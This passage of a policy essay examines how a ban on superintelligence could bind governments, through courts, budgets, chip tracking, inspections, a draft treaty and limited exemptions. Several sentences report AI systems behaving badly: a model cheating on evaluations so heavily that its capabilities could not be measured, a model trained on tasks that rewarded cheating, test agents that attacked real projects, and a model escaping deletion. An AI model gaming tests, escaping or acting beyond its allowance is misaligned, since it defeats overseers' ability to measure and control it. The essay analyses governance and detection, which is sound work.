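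Such protection is less secure in the United States. The law allows a president to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

Inspectors also depend on what an agency shows them. In Britain, a judge-led commissioner's office with security-cleared staff oversees surveillance by the intelligence services. MI5 told the office only in February 2019 that it had serious problems with how it stored and deleted intercepted data. A tribunal later found that MI5 had been handling such data unlawfully since late 2014. An AI regulator would need its own way to discover government projects, such as checking records of electricity use and chip purchases.

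Courts can order a government to stop a project, which avoids the weakness of fines. Agencies told to clean up waste often said Congress hadn't given them the money, but a ministry can't use that excuse when a judge tells it to shut a project down. Governments sometimes obey such orders even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, and he gave them back.

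The steel companies knew that the government had taken their mills, but people who suspect a secret programme usually can't prove that it affects them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to surveillance by lawyers and journalists because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A ban could name bodies with a right to sue, such as the regulator or, in America, the states. If the Justice Department still held its 1985 view, it would object to a suit by a regulator whose head the president could dismiss, so it would be sensible to give states the right as well.

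Courts need a procedure for handling secret evidence. Since 2013 British judges have been able to hear national security evidence in closed civil hearings, where a cleared "special advocate" represents the side that can't see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the secret material with that side, which makes mistakes hard to spot. A judge also needs the power to suspend a training run before hearing the full argument, because the run could finish before the case does.

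### Money and computing power

A legislature can enforce a ban without winning a lawsuit against the ministry, by refusing to fund the banned work. In the United States it is a crime for a federal manager even to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. But determined officials can find money elsewhere. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. White House staff kept the Contras supplied using donations from abroad and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. An AI company could similarly lend a ministry its engineers and data centres for free.

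Budget control is also easier for large projects than for small ones. The pause in the US House bill begins at training runs of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that, so about 2,900 chips could finish such a run in 100 days. The chips would cost around $90 million, less than a thousandth of what the United States spends on intelligence in a year. With cooling, they would draw roughly 4 megawatts, while the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah has a capacity of 65 megawatts, according to press reports. An ASI project would probably need far more than this, so a committee that reads classified budgets would have a better chance of noticing it.

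Chips may be easier to control than money, because governments buy them from private companies. A law could require chip makers and data centre operators to report every large sale or lease to the regulator, whoever the customer is, using a secure channel for classified orders. Experience with nuclear contractors suggests that enforcement against suppliers avoids the constitutional argument about whether one agency can sue another. The law should forbid the government to reimburse suppliers' fines, or suppliers will have little reason to refuse an illegal order. This control weakens if a ministry makes its own chips, already owns enough, or gets much more out of each one through better algorithms.

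### Officials and staff

The threat of prison frightens officials more than a fine on their ministry does. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilians of breaking hazardous waste law while managing a chemical weapons programme at the US Army's Aberdeen site in Maryland. They received probation and community service, and an appeals court rejected their claim that working for the government made them immune. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Proceeding against Crown employees* says that it won't prosecute civil servants as a substitute for their department, but may prosecute them where it would prosecute anyone else for the same conduct.

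People are harder to convict when their superiors wanted them to break the law. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials involved in the Iran–Contra affair, including Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary who was about to stand trial. In 2009 the Obama administration said it wouldn't prosecute CIA interrogators who had acted in good faith on the Justice Department's legal advice, even though the administration had withdrawn that advice. A time limit for prosecution that outlasts several elections would help, since a new government may be less protective of its predecessor's staff, but a new government can't undo a pardon. Threatening engineers with life in prison could also make them hide an accident they might otherwise have reported.

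Staff are most likely to know about a secret project, but officials may block their reports. American intelligence staff can already report to Congress through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In 2019 one of them used this process to complain about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after taking advice from the Justice Department. The complaint reached Congress some weeks later, after public pressure, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the next year. A ban on ASI should therefore let staff report directly to the legislative committee or the regulator, so that no official can withhold their reports.

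This protection will be less useful if AI takes over much of AI research, because fewer people will be there to report anything.

### Inspectors from abroad

Foreign inspectors don't answer to the head of government whose project they are examining, and their own countries have a strong interest in what they find. They could therefore resist pressure from that leader better than any domestic body. But the host government can keep them out. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and a military AI laboratory would be an obvious place to use such a power.

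## Checking that other governments comply

Police can search a company they suspect of breaking the law and seize its computers, but nobody can do that to a foreign government unless it agrees or has lost a war. A government also decides what its published budget reveals, and its intelligence services are experienced at keeping secrets. During the Second World War the United States spent about $2 billion building the atomic bomb and had more than 100,000 people working on it at once, while most members of Congress knew nothing about the project. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned what it was for only when he became president.

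The Soviet government knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. It had spies inside the project, and in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. Rivals do sometimes discover secret state projects, but a country that had given up building superintelligence would want a more reliable way to detect violations, early enough to respond.

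### Why inspections can threaten security

Countries rarely agree to limit their weapons, and people usually blame the fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a country could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked. It usually won't, because inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection does both, so the two sides can't make a deal.

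The more a government could gain by cheating, the better the inspections need to be. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a government values a secret lead in AI at 10 and would lose 40 if exposed. A detection chance above 25% should then deter it. If it values the lead at 100, even certain detection won't, and a government that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance might value it that highly.

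In Coe and Vaynman's more elaborate model, monitoring also has to be better when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapon would greatly shift the balance of power. One hopeful result is that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, if inspections gave away no other secrets. Inspectors could then see everything, and the inspecting country would be no worse off than without a deal. For AI, the time needed to restart a closed project weakens that result.

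The two needs conflicted in Iraq. The country had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that guarded him. He had good reason, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

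Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed stocks so low that France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

American and Soviet negotiators later found a way round the problem for medium-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, they used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

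Large data centres are hard to hide, but military AI chips look the same as commercial ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is harder when outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when both armies and economies depend heavily on it. Both conditions apply to AI. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections are riskiest at government sites, especially military ones, where inspectors may stumble on other secrets. A defence ministry's data centre might hold war plans and intercepted messages as well as the model being inspected.

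### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons for every member state, including its armed forces, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to bring it into force in 1975, but expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, later estimated that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons across the country in the late 1980s. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise.

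In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused them of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right to inspect the site, and several respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by Matthew Meselson, one of those scientists, then visited the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

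By then insiders had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. Alibek defected in 1992. He said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Earlier inspections might therefore have caught the Soviet violations and also reassured Soviet scientists that the Americans were complying.

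Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence and commercial secrets without reliably detecting violations. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

An anthrax weapons plant is easier to hide than a large AI project, since it can pass for a vaccine factory and needs little electricity. The case is a better guide to whether many people can keep a project secret. A government kept tens of thousands of people working on a banned technology for well over a decade, and its rivals learned the scale of the work only when a senior scientist left.

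### What inspectors have caught and missed

Nuclear safeguards are the longest-running alternative. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to a collection of precedents that accompanies Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

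Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency are good at monitoring what a country has declared. But in the 1980s they visited Iraq's main nuclear site twice a year without noticing a secret enrichment programme, part of which was in other buildings there. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up a stronger agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared material, though each country has to accept it separately.

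Detection worked better in North Korea. In 1992 the agency's laboratory analysis showed that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors had caught the violation, but nobody stopped North Korea from refusing a special inspection, leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. South Africa had the best outcome, because it dismantled the six nuclear bombs it had built and then let inspectors go through its records and sites.

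The Chemical Weapons Convention has stronger powers on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, known as a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one. Inspectors have watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Yet Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining in 2013, but according to the convention's own investigators, its air force dropped sarin in 2017. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and in 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury.

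These regimes have probably kept the number of nuclear states and the quantity of nerve gas far below what they would otherwise have been. They detect large, declared activities but miss some small, hidden ones. A few hidden litres of nerve gas need not defeat a treaty, but a single hidden project that succeeded in building superintelligence might.

### A draft treaty that binds governments

The draft by Scher and colleagues applies to governments directly. Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. Under Article IV, a party may neither conduct nor allow a training run above 10²⁴ operations. No article exempts armed forces or intelligence services. A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models, so a military couldn't train a published model as much as it liked.

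For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer has to submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then each approve the run in writing.

Most of the checking concerns chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared site and register it. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. This is more practical than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they require, although China's growing domestic chip industry complicates it.

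Scher and colleagues expect armed forces to resist all this. Article VII therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, much as the 1987 missile treaty relied on a sensor. The necessary technology isn't ready, and they cite an estimate that chip-based monitoring able to withstand a hostile state would take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, AI chips must be switched off at any site where inspectors can't verify what it is doing, so a defence ministry would have to admit foreign inspectors or go without its AI chips.

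Undeclared sites are harder to check. The draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention and gives the host 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the executive council must first approve the visit unanimously, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas the Convention allows an inspection unless a large majority objects. The two countries most capable of building superintelligence would therefore be among the hardest to inspect against their will. Each would depend on its own spies and satellites, which the draft forbids the other to obstruct, and might treat the other's veto as grounds for suspicion.

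People inside a secret project may be the best remaining source of information. The draft protects officials and contractors who report violations, cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them, and requires parties to offer them and their families asylum. Pasechnik had no such promise when he defected. But these protections would be hard to enforce inside the country the whistleblower accuses.

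Punishments start with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and escalate to cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A party needs credible evidence to act, but not the council's prior permission, and the other parties agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about bombing a nuclear-armed rival apply here too.

A party can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This makes sudden withdrawal less dangerous to everyone else, but it also makes the right to leave much less reassuring to a government worried about cheating.

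Scher and colleagues say that it is hard to predict how well these measures would stop covert state-backed projects, and that gathering intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities may be impossible. They imagine world leaders having to weigh the risk that a hidden project builds superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

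### How long a hidden cluster would need

The limit on chips is supposed to make the limit on training hard to break. Scher and colleagues assume that one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic but realistic if engineers use low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about two years to do 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would take about 12 days.

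Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and at that rate these times would shrink fast. If a treaty fixed its limits and let research continue, its inspectors would soon be monitoring the wrong buildings.

| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 |
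| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 330 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days | 110 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 12 |

After four years, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could do in nine days the work that once took it two years. Chips are also improving, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. Together the two trends would cut the electricity needed by a factor of almost five each year, so work that takes a conspicuous 10-megawatt site today would take about 0.4 megawatts in two years.

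For this reason, the draft restricts research into both algorithms and more efficient chips. Checking those restrictions requires different methods, because a few people can work out an algorithm on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers and track where they work, which seems feasible while the leading companies employ only around 5,000 of them. Flyorov relied on the same sort of clue when he drew his inference from the missing papers. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers trying an unusual approach might escape notice.

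A project can break the limit without building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and two other proposals set their absolute limit at 10²⁷. A thousand chips would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷, while 100,000 would need about four months. So for now, large hidden projects probably matter most.

### The odds of finding a secret project

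In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre can get before nobody can find it. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers to humanity. Their findings, combined with figures from Scher and colleagues, give a rough picture, with each data centre's size measured by the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power.

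| Size | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Power | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 100–130 MW | Difficult to hide even for a state that tries |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 10 MW | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment, unless someone conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 MW | Its cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 4 months | 0.1 MW | It fits inside a 12-metre container |

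The 10-megawatt cut-off depends heavily on one open test, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may detect more than the software did, but a government could also make a site harder to find, which the owners of those data centres weren't trying to do. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden state facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

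Electricity records are of limited use for finding secret data centres, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also be a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Scher and Thiergart point out that a military could avoid the grid altogether, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough power for 100,000 chips. Satellite images might show the digging for an underground site but not its purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest also checking building designs for hidden rooms and looking at suppliers' records, since a data centre needs much specialised equipment besides chips.

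Another approach is to count chips and see how many are missing. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest secret cluster could then contain at most that many chips, and probably far fewer, because the missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already reached China illicitly.

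The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its *AI 2040* sets out a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips at today's count. If each were as powerful as an H100 and one group controlled them all, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and 10²⁷ in about 39 days.

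Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring only if open projects continue. If everyone else has stopped, a slow hidden project can still come first, though its slowness would give spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess on which the team disagreed.

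None of these studies gives a reliable probability of catching a hidden state project. They suggest that detection is likely for a very large project but unlikely for a small one, and that governments should start counting chips before they lose track of more of them. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres.

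### Why an exemption would make checking harder

If a treaty exempted governments, each government would give up the right to find out whether its rival is building superintelligence, which is what it most wants to know. The treaty would seem easier to verify, but that's because exempt projects can't break the rules, so nobody has to check them. Inspectors wouldn't need to enter military bases, so the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security would be much milder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes a related point, that verification has to withstand more determined cheating if military AI isn't exempt.

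The exemption would also make it harder to police everyone else. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of 1,000 chips at an undeclared site is a violation whatever its owner uses it for, so inspectors only have to find it. If defence work were exempt, the owner could say the chips belonged to a defence project. Inspectors would then have to establish the purpose of a secret programme, and its government would refuse to discuss it.

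Chip counts would also become less reliable. They depend on every chip that leaves a factory turning up at a declared site or on a list of destroyed chips. If armed forces took 5% of the world's frontier chips for exempt work, another million would drop out of the count, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are missing now. Other clues, such as a sudden demand for electricity or the disappearance of well-known researchers, would lose their value too, because they would have a lawful explanation.

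Nuclear inspectors already face a small version of this problem. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a military submarine. Some submarine reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb, so a government could in principle claim that the material was at sea while using it to make weapons. No country has used the provision so far, but arms control experts have worried about it for decades. Exempting governments from an AI treaty would leave a wider gap, because the exempt activity could be the same one the treaty bans for everyone else.

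## Partial exemptions for safety testing, defence research and joint projects

Nuclear inspectors have to accept the submarine clause because some governments wanted naval reactors and wouldn't have agreed to safeguards that ruled them out. Governments will have specific needs under an AI ban too, which may include testing models, preparing defences, responding to an emergency, or building one closely guarded system with other countries. A legislature can allow any of these without exempting the state altogether. But each permission needs a written limit, because a ministry that wants to build a prohibited system will look for the permission that comes closest to covering it.

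### Testing models that others have built

A ban needs testers because nobody can tell from a model's weights what it can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the finished system's abilities, but they limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities in advance. Some proposals depend entirely on testing. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable, so the pause could not start without the institutes.

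Testers also need deep access to models. According to Uppsala University (2026), METR reported in June 2026 that one OpenAI model cheated so much on tests that METR couldn't reliably measure the model's capabilities. To find out what such a model can do, testers may have to remove its safety filters, connect it to other software or train it further.

ControlAI's draft bill gives inspectors some of this access but doesn't protect them from prosecution for using it. Clause 25 lets them operate and test any AI system, and lets them hide the tests from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass. But clause 9 makes it a crime to operate an ASI system, and the bill has no exception for inspectors. Staff at the AI Security Institute who trained a model further to see how well it could hack might also break clause 7, the ban on development. Doing so as part of research for another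 purpose would be no defence. A court might decide that clause 25 implies permission, but staff facing a possible life sentence would want an explicit exception in the bill.

Running a finished model is clearly testing, and training a new one is clearly development, even if the purpose is safety. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, they learned something useful by making a more dangerous system. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, falls between the two because it changes the model's weights and may make it more capable.

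A limit on computing power could allow safety testing while still restricting larger training runs. The draft treaty lets anyone train with up to 10²² operations without approval, which 16 H100 chips can perform in about a week. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so testers could do it more than a dozen times within the limit. Reinforcement learning can need much more computing power, and testers would need approval to exceed the limit.

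The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves a bigger gap. Its technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the 10²⁴ limit, unless the United States or China vetoed them. A government could then argue that nobody can recognise a dangerous model without building one first. To close this gap, a statute should restrict testers to models that somebody else has already trained, make them delete their copies afterwards and forbid them to share the weights with other agencies. The draft treaty has a similar safeguard, since governments would see only a summary of the test results and could not access another country's model without its owner's consent.

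Seized models could become another way round the ban. ControlAI's draft would require courts to order their destruction unless someone needs them for "evidential or investigative purposes", so an intelligence service could keep a model by leaving an investigation open for years. A testing body's job can also change. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security, without an Act of Parliament. An exemption should therefore list what testers may do rather than name an institution. It should also require secure test environments, since the institute's agents attacked real people's projects in July.

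### Defensive research

The Biological Weapons Convention bans dangerous germs only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exemption exists because scientists can hardly develop a vaccine without the germ it targets, but governments decide for themselves what counts as protective.

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to make only harmless bacteria. The Pentagon's intelligence arm was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine, after Russian scientists had reported creating one.

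Officials said that all three were defensive, since the country couldn't protect its troops without knowing what an enemy might use. Critics objected most strongly to the bomblet. A separate clause of the convention bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for protective work. On the critics' reading, the bomblet was illegal whatever the CIA wanted it for. No one ever formally ruled on the question.

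A defence ministry could argue that if a rival might be working on superintelligence, building superintelligence counts as research into the threat. An exemption for "defensive" work would therefore cover almost anything a military wanted to do, and inspectors would have to judge the military's intentions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows protective research, but sets a physical limit that inspectors can check without having to establish a country's motive. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and may make them only at a few small declared sites.

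A limit on quantity would work less well for AI, because even one superintelligence is too many. Legislators can safely let defence laboratories run existing models, repair software and build tools that detect attacks, as long as the laboratories follow the same training limits as everyone else. A broader exemption would have to rely on the laboratory's ability to control what it builds.

### Waivers with a time limit

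A president or prime minister might want a waiver if spies reported that a rival was about to finish a superintelligence, and could grant one within hours. A legislature would take longer to decide, but it could refuse the request.

Both main drafts contain temporary emergency powers that could serve as models for a waiver. Under clause 29 of ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary can order someone to stop work on a dangerous system for up to six months, and renew the order after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately for security reasons, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. ControlAI's easy renewal is reasonable for an order that restricts AI work, but a waiver would permit work that the ban otherwise prohibits, so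 it should lapse unless others agree to continue it.

A more basic weakness of time limits is that the model still exists after the waiver expires. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 260 times the treaty's limit. A waiver would therefore need to cap operations as well as days, and require the model to be deleted at the end. Deletion wouldn't help if the model had already escaped or been copied.

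The Groom Lake waiver showed how easily presidents can keep renewing a permission, and giving legislators a chance to end one may not help much. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, but Congress didn't vote on ending any until 2019.

Requiring legislators to vote on each waiver is safer, though they may have to rely on intelligence they can't check. In August 1964, with only two senators voting against, Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam, partly because of a reported second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Historians now think that attack never happened. A report that a rival is close to superintelligence could be just as wrong and much harder to test.

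### The 1946 plan for nuclear energy

Governments could also agree that none of them may build dangerous AI alone, and set up one international project instead. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946.

Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led a committee on how to control atomic energy. Its advisers included Robert Oppenheimer and were chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which they completed in March, concluded that inspections alone wouldn't work. Power stations and bombs required much of the same mining and processing, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do next.

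The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that enriched it or made plutonium. National governments and private firms would have to give up this work, but they could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant wouldn't need to establish its purpose, because its existence would be a violation. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. It would also study atomic explosives, partly to recognise secret work elsewhere.

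The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first, all existing bombs destroyed within three months, and controls to follow. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan couldn't work without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

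The plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, since he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945.

An AI plan would have the advantage that nobody has a superintelligence to surrender. But American companies lead the field, so negotiators would again have to decide what the leading country gives up first. Spreading facilities around the world would also give less protection. A government that seized a uranium plant would alarm everyone and still have to build its bombs, whereas a spy could copy a finished model without anyone noticing.

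### One AI project for the world

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, proposed an AI "island" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. It would be a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts could work on what he called God-like AI. All other attempts to build such AI would be illegal, and nothing could leave for commercial use until it was provably safe. Two months later the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

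*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution based on a similar idea. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. Anyone could still build narrow AI models.

Miotti, who founded ControlAI, later helped write *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then develop powerful AI that people can control. The plan includes a multinational laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies, under the kind of security that protects military secrets. GUARD would share its results with member countries once it had proved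 them safe, which would give a country like Nigeria a reason to join.

The proposals differ most in whether they limit the joint project itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several. Tolga Bilge would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models using more than 10²³ operations, and would let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under those limits, only the laboratory could have trained DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company has already released and which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sets its limits by risk instead of computing power. A joint laboratory could build "very high-risk" AI, but nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

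Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively supports a more ambitious project. The project would build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and then build superintelligence.

The obvious objection to exempting a joint project is that an international team could build the same unaligned system as anyone else. Scher and colleagues reject such a project as a substitute for a halt because nobody at any organisation knows how to align very advanced AI. Wherever a training limit is set, governments will ask why they can't build models slightly above it for their own important projects if those models are safe. If such models might be dangerous, the same risk applies to the joint project.

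Supporters can reply that some systems are too risky for six competing builders but acceptable for one careful builder. On the earlier invented numbers, a joint project (4%) is much better than exemptions for three racing governments (22%), but still worse than a ban that everyone obeys. A ceiling like Bilge's is meant to mark out the acceptable range, though nobody knows where the upper edge should be.

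Good management might reduce the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development, and plans for what to do if the risk proves unacceptable or insiders try to seize power. The team would need authority to stop the work, since the project's members would be impatient for results. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving that authority to governments. An international body would hold most of the world's frontier computing power, and member states would keep off-switches. This would make it harder for the host country to take over, but a hostile member could use its switch to blackmail the others.

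A joint project wouldn't prevent misuse by its own members. When the podcast's host pointed out that GUARD's discoveries could also be used for harm, Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem and suggested giving some results only to member governments. Those governments would then have tools that their citizens lacked, much as they would under a national monopoly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared the plan in *A Narrow Path* to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. If GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, as another comment proposed, the plan might attract industry support, but the commercial pressure to hurry would return.

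Smaller countries that can't build frontier models alone, such as Sweden, might enter a joint project mainly to get access to better models, and then press for a higher ceiling. Uppsala University notes that Europe's best AI for cybersecurity comes from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government issued and can revoke.

The founding treaty would need to set the ceiling, bar members from running national branches of the project, and spread the project's computers among several countries. National laws would need matching exceptions. ControlAI's own draft bill has none for a project like GUARD, so British scientists who did GUARD's more advanced work in London could be committing an offence.

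### When development could resume

Scher and colleagues' treaty also leads eventually to a joint project, but only after researchers have learned how to align what it builds. They suggest four conditions for lifting the halt, which they think could take decades to meet:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
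- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

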